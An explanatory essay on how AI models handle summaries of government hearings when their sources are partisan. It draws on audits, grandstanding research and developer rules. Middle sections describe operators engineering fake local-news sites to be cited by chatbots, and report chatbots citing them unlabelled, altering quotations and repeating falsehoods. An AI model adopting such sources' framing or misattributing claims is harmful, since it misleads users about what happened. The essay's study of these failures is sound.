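# How an AI assistant should summarize a government proceeding when its sources are partisan

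## What is a government proceeding, and why do people meet it as partisan clips?

A government proceeding is an official event at which people speak on the record, such as a committee hearing, floor debate, press briefing or council meeting. It produces a primary record, which is material from the event itself, such as full video, a transcript, written testimony or a list of votes. Many people never open that record. They see a short video clip with somebody's caption on it, and a growing number of them ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini about it.

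In a typical request, a user pastes a 40-second clip of a cabinet secretary snapping at a member of Congress, captioned as the secretary demolishing the member, and asks what happened at the hearing.

For example, on June 3, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee and clashed with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, over President Trump's health. The conservative blog Power Line (2026) reproduced a post saying that Rubio "SHREDS" Lieu. At Townhall, also conservative, *Reps. Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs Turned Today's Foreign Affairs Committee Hearing* (Curtis, 2026) called the hearing a circus in its full headline and blamed the two Democrats for the disorder. On the left, AlterNet's *Trump officials 'in a bind'* relayed praise for Lieu's questioning in what appears to be the same exchange. All three sources are partisan, meaning they select or present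 events to help one political side. From their captions and headlines, a reader learns that a quarrel took place and gets the writer's commentary on who won. To learn the hearing's purpose, what Rubio said in his prepared testimony, and what the other members asked, the reader would need to consult the record.

### How a hearing runs

Hearings are the main formal way for committees to gather information early in policy making, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide *Hearings in the House of Representatives*. The details below apply to the US House; other legislatures have their own rules.

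The committee chair, who comes from the majority party, generally controls the schedule and the agenda. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025), the chair must give at least a week's public notice of a hearing's date, place and subject. The chair can give shorter notice if the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) agrees there is good cause, or if the committee votes for it.

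Most of the remaining rules appear in the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). Witnesses should, where practicable, submit written testimony beforehand and only summarize it aloud. The committee should post that text 24 hours ahead if it can, and at the latest one day after the witness appears. Witnesses from outside government must disclose related federal grants and foreign payments from the past three years. The minority is entitled to call its own witnesses on at least one day of hearings.

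At the hearing, the chair announces the subject in an opening statement, and the ranking member often gives one too. The witnesses summarize their testimony, and then members question them. Each member who wants a turn gets five minutes with each witness. Turns usually alternate between the parties in order of seniority, though some committees call on members in the order they arrived. A committee can also allow longer rounds, with equal time for both parties.

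If 40 members each use a single five-minute turn, the questioning alone lasts three hours and 20 minutes, and a 40-second clip covers a third of one percent of it. Because turns alternate, an attack and the reply to it fall in different turns, sometimes far apart, so a clip may show one without the other.

A House Oversight Committee hearing in October 2021 on the government's response to Hurricane Ida had both features. The witness was Deanne Criswell, head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Roll Call's *It's an empty room and hardly anyone's watching* describes how Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican, used his time to list crises at the border, in prices and in Afghanistan. Another Republican asked Criswell about border policy, and she answered that her agency does not get involved in immigration policy. Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, replied to the Republicans with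 a list of crises inherited from the Trump administration, then asked Criswell whether a government shutdown would have created a crisis for her, and she said yes. A clip of either congressman would show a recognizable argument but contain little about hurricanes.

### Markups, floor debates, briefings and councils

People often call other kinds of proceedings "hearings", and the difference affects what a summary can claim. A markup, for example, is a committee meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. House committees must give three days' notice of a markup and publish the bill's text at least 24 hours ahead. Members cannot vote by proxy, and a majority of the committee must be present to send the bill to the full House. Unlike most hearings, a markup produces a decision, but it is only the committee's decision, and the bill is still far from becoming law.

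In a floor debate, members of the full chamber address one another, usually without witnesses. At a press briefing, an official or spokesperson takes questions from reporters, and opposition politicians have no automatic right to speak. A council meeting often combines debate and votes with a period for residents' comments, so an angry speaker at the microphone may not hold office.

Some events fall outside these forms. Oversight Democrats (2026) alleged in *Republicans’ Loss of Operational Control of the Oversight Committee* that the committee's majority had replaced traditional hearings with informal, off-the-record "roundtables". This is one party's account of the other and needs to be attributed to that party. If an event was a roundtable, an assistant has no reason to expect the notice, posted testimony or alternating turns of a House hearing.

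### Why the clip arrives first

Roughly 90 people were watching the live stream when Norman spoke. The larger audience comes afterwards. The Brennan Center's *A Warped Incentive Structure for Members of Congress* (2026) cites an unnamed House member who said that a floor speech reaches only the viewers of C-SPAN, the channel that televises Congress, until the member reposts the video on social media and gets a "multiplier effect".

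The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ties this habit to a loss of legislative power. Party leaders now push many bills straight to a vote, which leaves ordinary members little time to shape them, and new members are less likely to sit on the most important committees. A viral moment lets these members take a public stand without sponsoring anything, and it can also bring in money. Donations through the two main online platforms, ActBlue for Democrats and WinRed for Republicans, grew from almost nothing in the late 2000s to 40 percent of all contributions in the 2020 election cycle. The share of House candidates' money that came from their own states fell from about 75 percent in 2016 to 62 percent in 2022. The center points to Joe Wilson, the South Carolina Republican who shouted "You lie!" at President Obama during a 2009 address to Congress and then raised about a million dollars,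 within a day by one account and within a week by another.

This account rests on interviews, anecdotes and donation totals, which make the incentive plausible but don't measure how much a given clip earns. The center also wants changes to campaign finance, which the argument supports. Mike Levin, a California Democrat and one of the interviewees, said that the people rewarded on television and social media for outrageous behavior do not reflect the vast majority of members. If Levin is right, a user who knows Congress through clips has a skewed sample of its members as well as of its hearings.

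The speeches themselves are better measured. In *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, the political scientist Park (2023) counted a statement as grandstanding if the member denounced or praised a person or institution, took a policy position on subjective grounds, or asked questions to embarrass or attack a witness. Asking a witness for facts or an expert opinion did not count. Park randomly selected 3,000 paragraphs of members' statements in House hearings. Online workers then made 30,000 comparisons between pairs of paragraphs, each time choosing the one that sounded more like grandstanding. Of 387 applicants, only the 169 who passed a screening test did the work.

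To turn those choices into scores, Park used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for building a scale out of pairwise comparisons. It takes the probability that worker k picks paragraph j over paragraph i to be

exp(b_k(a_j − a_i)) / (1 + exp(b_k(a_j − a_i)))

Here a_i and a_j are how strongly the two paragraphs grandstand, and b_k is how well the worker can tell. The probability is one half when the paragraphs grandstand equally and moves towards one as the gap widens. Park then trained text-analysis models on 2,700 of the scored paragraphs and tested them in combination on the other 300. The predictions correlated with the human-based scores at 0.703, which is decent for averages over many statements but less reliable for judging any single one. The final model scored 1,026,677 statements from 12,821 hearings between 1997 and 2016, on a scale from 0 to 100.

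People often repeat the 6.6 percent figure from this work, which is the average rise in vote share for members whose average grandstanding score jumped by more than 10 points from one two-year Congress to the next. But this is a raw average over an unusual group, since in 72 percent of cases a member's score moved by less than about 4.5 points between terms. Park's main estimate compares each member with the same member in other terms and controls for factors such as challenger quality, campaign spending and the district's partisan lean. In that estimate, a grandstanding score 10 points higher is associated with a vote share about 0.7 percentage points higher.

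Park calls the findings correlational. The comparison controls for whatever stays constant about a member, but something else that changed in the same term could have caused both the speeches and the votes. The score had no relation to a member's vote share in the previous election, which is evidence against the simplest reverse explanation, that members grandstand because their seats have become safe. The link also may not depend on the hearings themselves, since Park told Roll Call that grandstanding in hearings is a good proxy for a member's political messaging everywhere else.

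The pattern of who grandstands most fits the Brennan Center's account fairly well. Park (2021), in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, argued that committee members turn to political messages when their legislative power is limited. Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024) also found higher grandstanding scores among the minority party, and in hearings about a problem than in hearings about a particular bill or about how an existing policy is working. The gaps between types of hearing are small, 0.65 and 1.4 points on the 100-point scale. They also think news coverage encourages grandstanding. Their example is a January 2024 Senate hearing with the heads of several technology companies, where much of the coverage focused on one senator telling Mark Zuckerberg that he had blood on his hands.

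Partisans on both sides describe the incentive similarly. Power Line attributed the Democrats' conduct to a "mania for video clips". A commentator in the AlterNet piece wanted members to push officials into saying ridiculous things under oath so the moments would "make the rounds on social media". Witnesses can also create material for clips. After Attorney General Pam Bondi attacked legislators at an oversight hearing in February 2026, Joshua Huder of Georgetown University told The Washington Times (2026) that her approach created viral moments against her.

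The clips then appear where people now get their news. The Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report (2026), which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that social media and video networks had become the most widely used source of news. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that 54 percent of respondents use them for news, compared with 52 percent for television and 51 percent for news organizations' own sites and apps. The margins are small, and many people use all three.

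### Faithfulness and accuracy

A user who asks what happened at a hearing may want to know what people said, whether it was true, or both. A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true, and a statement is accurate if it agrees with the facts.

Suppose a witness tells a committee that a bridge opened in 2019, when it actually opened in 2021. "The witness said that the bridge opened in 2019" is a faithful summary of a false statement. "The witness said that the bridge opened in 2021" gives the right year but misreports the testimony. "The bridge opened in 2019" matches the testimony but makes the witness's mistake the assistant's own claim. Naming the speaker, which is called attribution, avoids this last error. An assistant that knows the real date can add it in a separate sentence and cite a source for it.

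A summary is faithful only to its source, so it can match a partisan caption perfectly and still misdescribe the hearing. The same thing happens with ordinary journalism. Roll Call reported that the 6.6 percent figure held "even controlling for other factors", but in Park's published article it is the raw average. (Roll Call was writing before publication, and the draft may have differed.) An assistant that summarized the news story accurately would still tell its user something the published study does not support.

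### How many people ask

*Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49 percent of American adults now use chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, though Pew Research Center changed the wording of its question in between. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, found that about a quarter use them daily. Among all adults, 42 percent search for information with chatbots, but only 13 percent say they get news from them. Six in ten read the AI summaries that appear above search results, which means many people get an AI's account of an event without opening a chatbot.

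The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose worldwide from 7 to 10 percent in a year, but Press Gazette points out that it is not rising in the United States or Britain. None of these surveys counts questions about hearings, but they show what people who use chatbots for news want from them: 42 percent ask follow-up questions, 34 percent ask for summaries and 33 percent ask whether a source is reliable. In the 27 markets where the institute asked about clicking through to the original story, 9 percent of respondents used chatbots for news and 4 percent said they always or often clicked. By their own account, somewhat more than half of these users do not regularly look at the source.

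## What do assistants do today when partisan sources are what they find?

Assistants often cite the partisan sources they find and seldom tell the user that the sources are partisan. Most of the evidence comes from the months before the US midterm elections of November 2026, when journalists and researchers asked chatbots about candidates. A few other audits used general news questions or false stories spread by foreign governments. None of this evidence comes from asking a chatbot to summarize a hearing, so it applies to that task only to the extent that the conditions are similar.

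### How a page gets into an answer

A language model learns from text that its developer collected before a cutoff date, and it depends on web search for anything more recent. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) follows the search process step by step. The model writes its own queries, a search tool returns a list of pages, and the model reads them and keeps a handful to cite. If the model never searches for a committee's website, or the search tool doesn't list it, the answer has to come from the other pages it found.

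Five models answered the same open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days before the election, producing more than 15,750 answers. The models searched for different things. Claude, Anthropic's model, searched for polls in 30 percent of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6 percent, while OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini barely searched for polls. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites and almost a fifth to candidates' campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either kind, and more than half of its citations were to news. Most pairs of models shared less than 10 percent of their sources when answering the same question on the same day.

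Much of the primary record of a congressional hearing is on government websites, so GPT's habits look more useful here than Claude's. This is a guess, because the government pages in this study mostly belonged to state election offices, which are an obvious place to look for voting information. A model that readily cites campaign sites may also cite a member's press release.

### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

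Some partisan sources are hard to recognize because political groups run them but present them as independent local newspapers. These are known as pink slime sites. The Juneau Independent, a real local outlet, reported on two of them in Alaska. It found that an organization called American Independent Media is behind The Alaska Independent, which is unrelated to the Juneau paper, and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind The Alaska Navigator.

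In September 2026, analysts at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit in Politico Magazine of how chatbots use such sites. They chose 12 lookalikes, six on each side, and asked seven chatbots about election matters that those sites covered. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site. In 7.7 percent, a partisan site was the only source named in the text of the answer, even if other links appeared afterwards. Only one answer described a cited site as partisan.

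ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8 percent of its answers. Copilot and Perplexity followed at 54.2 percent each, then Claude at 50, Gemini at 41.7, Meta AI at 37.5 and Grok at 29.2. These percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, which would mean 17 answers for ChatGPT and seven for Grok. The gap between those two is probably real, but only three answers separate Copilot from Gemini, and a second run could easily reverse their order.

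Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published much more often during the period. That could plausibly explain the gap without any political preference in the chatbots, but the audit can't confirm this because it doesn't compare sites with similar numbers of articles. The two percentages add up to the overall 48.2, so essentially no answer cited lookalikes from both sides.

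NewsGuard benefits commercially from a finding that chatbots fail to label partisan sites, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Its choice of questions probably affects the numbers more than this interest does. The analysts asked about things the 12 sites had covered, so the 48.2 percent figure estimates how often chatbots cite a lookalike when a relevant one exists. The rate for political questions in general could be much lower. NewsGuard's test is closer to a question about a hearing that partisans have already posted about, although those partisans are often open about which side they support.

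Reporting for the US public broadcaster NPR, Huo (2026) tested a different group of sites in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*. When asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district care about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan". It cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose 16 stories were all about McCann. The Beacon is one of ten supposed local news sites that each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race. Nobody has established who runs them. The House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement, and another promoted candidate said she didn't know who was responsible.

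Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that NPR wrote 37 questions and ran each once on ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search on October 22 and 23. ChatGPT cited the network's sites in 19 answers. Gemini never cited them, though it declined to answer seven times, and they did not appear on Google's first page of results.

Gemini's clean result seems somewhat inconsistent with the 41.7 percent in NewsGuard's audit. But the two tests used different sites, and Google may have already dealt with this network. In early October, at least one of the network's sites had ranked above Ballotpedia, a long-established election reference, in Google's results. Google told NPR that it had found a policy violation in that case and acted on it. Gemini's result may therefore be due more to the cleanup of one network than to any general skill at spotting partisan sites.

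After OpenAI responded to the findings, NPR ran one query five more times. ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time but described McCann as having the most detailed plan in only some of the answers. Both audits mainly counted citations, but an answer can cite a site without adopting its framing. It can cite a partisan page responsibly if it says who published the page and attributes the claims to them. The McCann answer compared several candidates but supported the comparison with a site that covers only one, which is a worse problem than linking to the site.

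### Why the partisan page is the one that turns up

The sites in NPR's test went up on September 15, and 36 of the 37 in the wider group were registered within eight minutes. The operator plainly had chatbots in mind. The sites explicitly allowed a long list of AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Many articles were written as questions and answers, and every site had a plain-text file listing its articles for AI systems to read. About five weeks later, ChatGPT cited the sites in half of its answers to NPR's questions.

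Partisan sources most easily shape assistants' answers on subjects that few others write about. One site in the network, the Wolverine State Report, covered five candidates for city councils in Michigan, and ChatGPT cited it for all five. Candidates can shape answers in the same way by openly promoting themselves. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature whom chatbots had only basic information about. After Lloyd published a question-and-answer page on his campaign website, the chatbots' answers connected his personal history to his policy goals.

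Lookalike sites are older than this technique. Tow Center's *Pink Slime*, a Columbia University study, traced $1.6 million from conservative political action committees in its investigation of the Metric Media network and examined fake newspapers in Illinois during the 2022 midterms. AFP's *Phony 'news' portals surpass US newspaper sites, researchers say* (2024) reported NewsGuard's warning that the sites were filling the void left by disappearing newspapers in the United States, which had lost almost two-thirds of its newspaper journalists since 2005.

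The same thing happens with sources that have no political purpose. For the Washington Post article *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, Duncan and Schaul (2026) asked chatbots from six companies to make a voter guide for an address in each of the nation's 3,100 counties. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, a tiny site that relies on AI to gather its data, in 22 percent of its answers, and Copilot cited it in 75 percent. The site listed the wrong committee jobs for several House members. It also credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the mistake. Meanwhile, Ballotpedia, which has a staff of roughly 90, had been blocking ChatGPT because of faulty security settings.

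In that case a better source existed, but the assistant could not open it. After the Post contacted OpenAI, ChatGPT's use of the Ballot Brief fell to 4 percent. Claude had relied on established nonprofit guides in the first round but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the second. In the companion story, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) traced many of the chatbots' errors to the websites they cited. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships to supply trusted election information, but these did not prevent significant errors.

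In press coverage, most hearings probably resemble a city council race more than a Senate race. A clash between a cabinet secretary and a well-known congressman draws plenty of reporters, but a subcommittee hearing on crop insurance may produce only a few press releases, some clips and perhaps a story in a trade publication. The official transcript often isn't published for months. Until then, an assistant that relies on a general search will mostly find what the participants published about themselves.

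### Accuracy, bias and opinion in ordinary news answers

Two wider audits graded the answers themselves. The first came from Forum AI, which uses experts to judge chatbot responses. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and that 90 percent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection.

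Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of election answers had at least one factual error. Since about nine in ten answers failed overall, more than half failed only because of bias or choice of sources. Those are real faults, but experts can disagree about them more than they would about a date, and the overall failure rate doesn't show how serious each one was. The newsletter Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, says the problems included a clear partisan lean and citations to foreign state-controlled outlets. It also reports a poll of voters who had used AI for political information or might do so, in which 44 percent said they would use it to summarize news or political topics and 43 percent to check facts.

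The second audit is older and its design is better documented. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent of answers, followed by accuracy at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent. A significant sourcing problem could mean that the cited page didn't support the claim, the answer gave no source, or nobody could verify the source it described. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity.

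The questions included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Much of this trouble therefore arose with reputable sources, and replacing a partisan page with a good one would not fix it. The graders had an interest in the outcome, since they work for organizations whose journalism the assistants reuse, and the EBU wants regulators to act. The EBU published the study with a toolkit on what a good answer looks like.

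The journalists also judged whether each answer distinguished fact from opinion. The EBU concluded that assistants struggle particularly with questions that require making this distinction and attributing claims to the right people. Excluding sourcing problems, 40 percent of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant problem, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini once quoted a satirical Radio France segment as if it were reporting. It also changed the wording of the quotation and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information.

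Hearings fall toward the difficult end of this range because people at them mostly state opinions, often phrased as facts or questions.

The assistants in this study are now well over a year old. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51 percent in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37 percent in the second. The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The exact percentages are not a reliable guide to the models of late 2026, but the ranking of hard and easy questions seems more likely to last.

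### The better results on foreign propaganda

The most encouraging evidence comes from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which reports a joint test with NewsGuard. The researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. One of the latter asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

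The chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as correct, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyze the claim or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, counting only failures to challenge the story in any way. The chatbots failed less often, even though the standard for search engines was generous. A results page passed if even one relevant link avoided repeating the falsehood uncritically, whether or not a real user would have clicked on it.

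The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. They still debunked the stories more often than not, and Google's usually did, but Microsoft Bing's usually failed to. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many answers marked as failures included useful context. The weaker result matters because far more Americans read these summaries than get news from chatbots.

Some of the chatbots' answers put important caveats too late. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, when the source was a video impersonating the magazine. It didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. A user who stopped reading before then would have believed the story.

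Chatbots did well here and badly with fake local newspapers partly because the tests measured different things. One graded whether the answer corrected a falsehood, and the others counted links, so the same answer could pass the first and fail the others. The supply of reliable sources also mattered. NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 stories, and Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources abound and reliable ones are sparse. Claude's results may show the same pattern, since state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where it failed.

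The same tools may repeat false claims when a story is newer. On October 20, 2026, a video that was probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published less than two weeks later, reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's falsehoods. One episode doesn't overturn the July test, but it is more like asking about a hearing on the evening it took place.

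Partisan accounts of hearings also differ from this kind of propaganda in that they often contain nothing false. The post saying that Rubio "SHREDS" Lieu is an opinion, and the clip under such a caption can be genuine. An assistant that reliably rejects an invented bombing would find no false claim to reject in such a post. It would have to recognize that the caption is one side's judgment and that the clip leaves out nearly all of the hearing. None of these audits measured whether assistants can do that.

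## What do developers, governments and broadcasters say a good answer should do?

AI developers, the US government and public broadcasters have all published rules on how an assistant should handle politics or news. They agree that an answer should be accurate, should not push a view the user didn't ask for, and should admit uncertainty. They disagree about which sources to trust, and about whether fairness means treating the sides equally or following the evidence. None of them wrote a rule for hearings, so applying their rules to one takes some interpretation.

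### Whose rules, and how binding

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) has long passages on objectivity, honesty and uncertainty, with sample answers labeled as compliant or as violations. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The August revision clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when a user's question is based on a partisan caption.

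Anthropic relies less on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain the company's priorities and leave much to the model's judgment, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. They accept that this makes Claude's behavior harder to predict and evaluate, and acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the document. Given the audit results, the same caution applies to every developer discussed here.

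xAI steers its chatbot Grok partly through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A developer can change a model's behavior this way without a full update, as the programmer Lucas Hansen told Fortune (2025). Between May and mid-July 2025, xAI changed what the prompt said about the media at least three times. The July wording is therefore good evidence of xAI's approach at that time and weaker evidence of what Grok's instructions are now.

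In the toolkit published with their 2025 audit, the EBU and the BBC say a good answer should be accurate and well sourced, clearly separate opinion from fact, and give enough context to understand the story. They have no power to enforce these criteria, but they want fixes for citations that don't support the claim, altered quotations, opinions presented as facts and missing background, among other failures.

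Only the federal rules are legally binding, and they cover the AI that government agencies buy, not the chatbot on a voter's phone. The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) is the text of an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. It directs agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles:

- Truth-seeking: the model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
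- Ideological neutrality: the model must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them.

The order has a political target, since its one example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a cause mostly associated with the left. In December 2025 the White House budget director turned the order into instructions for agencies. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", so its wording now applies equally to both sides.

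Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. They must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides and a channel for complaints. They can also ask for more, such as bias test results or the instructions that govern answers when reliable information is contradictory. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

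Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism looks fair, because an agency can meet the minimum requirement by collecting the vendor's own documents, without testing any answers.

The government is still adding the principles to its contracts. In October 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, issued AI contract rules ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The rules were due to take effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had objected to parts of an earlier draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Harper (2026)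 reported on October 23 that the Pentagon had then sent its purchasing officials guidance on the two principles (*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### Which sources to prefer

For factual questions, OpenAI wants evidence from "reliable sources" but does not list any. In its example about the population of Paraguay, the compliant answer comes from a web search and names its source, while the violation gives an old census figure. By the same reasoning, an assistant asked about last week's hearing should look it up. The broadcasters' sourcing criterion also requires the cited page to support the claim.

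xAI started from suspicion of the media. The programmer Simon Willison published instructions from Grok 4 in July 2025 that told it to search for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" on controversial questions and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. A slightly later copy of the prompt, posted online as *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), extended the assumption to users of X, the social network where many political clips circulate.

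That is a reasonable way to treat the caption on a clip. But the instruction is about subjective viewpoints, so it doesn't justify distrusting a reporter's account of who testified. Combining a range of partisan sources also doesn't produce a record of the proceeding, as the posts from both sides about the Rubio hearing showed.

Instructions about sources may also have political effects. Fortune reported an apparent rightward tilt in Grok's answers after the July change. The timing suggests that the line about the media contributed, but the new prompt also encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them, so the line about the media may have had little effect.

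These rules are all about choosing among other people's accounts. They contain no instruction to prefer a committee's video or transcript over coverage of the hearing, though "reliable sources" would presumably include both.

### When to give several views

OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish contested questions from settled ones. OpenAI's Model Spec says an assistant should generally give context without taking a side on moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal. Where a topic has several perspectives, the assistant should present the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Where there is no valid opposing view, OpenAI rules out "false neutrality". Askell and colleagues want Claude to use neutral terms and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

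OpenAI's formula combines how widely a claim is accepted with how much evidence supports it, and these can conflict. Half the country may accept a claim with very little evidence, and the Model Spec doesn't say which measure should take priority. Such conflicts are common in hearings, because a party's whole delegation may repeat the same doubtful figure.

OpenAI also says its assistant should not avoid a topic merely because it is sensitive, and it counts selective emphasis and omitting certain viewpoints among the ways an assistant could steer a user. Askell and colleagues say that being unhelpful is never trivially safe. Refusing to discuss a heated hearing would therefore be a poor answer under either company's rules.

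### When an official says something false

None of these documents exempts officials from correction. OpenAI considers it lying by omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. An assistant would seem to do this if it repeated a secretary's figure that it knows is wrong without correcting it, even if it attributed the figure properly. The correction can be brief. In one sample conversation, a user assumes that the Earth is flat. The compliant answer mentions the scientific consensus and asks why the user brought it up, while the answer marked as a violation lectures the user.

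Anthropic's constitution says Claude's confidence should follow the evidence, even where this conflicts with a government body's position. The broadcasters call for accuracy and context, which would lead to a similar result.

The executive order also requires truthful answers and contains no exception for members of the administration that issued it. A vendor might still hesitate to have its model correct a cabinet secretary, because one official could see the correction as truth-seeking and another as partisanship, and the agency decides which it is. If the agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the principles and failed to fix the problem, the order makes the vendor pay the decommissioning costs. This risk is inferred from the rules rather than from a documented case.

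When the assistant can't tell whether an official was wrong, it is safer to attribute the claim to the official without correcting it. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer highest and a confident wrong one lowest, with saying nothing in the middle. Mistakenly correcting accurate testimony would rank lowest.

### When the user wants one side

Most of these rules permit a one-sided answer if the user requests it. OpenAI says the assistant should generally fulfill requests for a perspective from any point on a spectrum of opinion, and its sample answer argues for a three-story limit on buildings and omits the case against it. Askell and colleagues do not treat persuasive writing as dishonest, because the user knows that Claude isn't offering its own view. The executive order allows partisan judgments when the user prompts them.

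By contrast, the Grok prompt *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* lets the model ignore the restriction and pursue a "non-partisan viewpoint" when a user tries to force a partisan response to a subjective political question. This rule was probably aimed at demands for a one-word verdict on a political controversy. Applied literally, it would also let Grok override a fairly ordinary request, such as a debate student asking it to "summarize the hearing as a Republican would".

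A summary needs more care than an argument because readers expect it to tell them what happened. If a user asks for the Democrats' best points from a hearing, the assistant can select those points and label them that way. It shouldn't invent a concession by the witness or call the list a summary of the hearing.

Many users never ask for a one-sided answer. Someone who pastes the "SHREDS" caption and asks what happened has shown a point of view, but has not asked for the answer to share it. OpenAI says the facts in an answer to an objective question should not change with the user's phrasing. The person who pastes Power Line's caption and the person who pastes AlterNet's praise for Lieu should therefore get the same account of the exchange.

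A developer building on OpenAI's models can also set a viewpoint in advance, and the Model Spec acknowledges that the user may not know this. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some forms of deception, and the company doesn't want outside developers introducing bias into ChatGPT itself. But an advocacy group's own bot for summarizing hearings could still lean heavily to one side.

### Equal treatment or balance by evidence

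Anthropic has made the best-known case for equal treatment. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's goal of "political even-handedness" means treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. A developer can check for this without deciding who is right, for example by giving the model matched pairs of political prompts, as the budget office's memo suggests. Equal treatment also limits the harm from a model's own bias, because a model that has absorbed one side's assumptions will probably misjudge the evidence in that side's favor.

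People who want balance to follow the evidence reply that equal treatment can mislead. If one party says something true and the other something false, reporting only that they disagree helps the party that was wrong. It also gives politicians a reason to make wilder claims, since any claim will get equal space. But somebody has to judge the evidence, and people who distrust the judge will see the corrections as bias. Much of what members argue about, such as whether a program is worth its cost, also depends on values that evidence can't rank.

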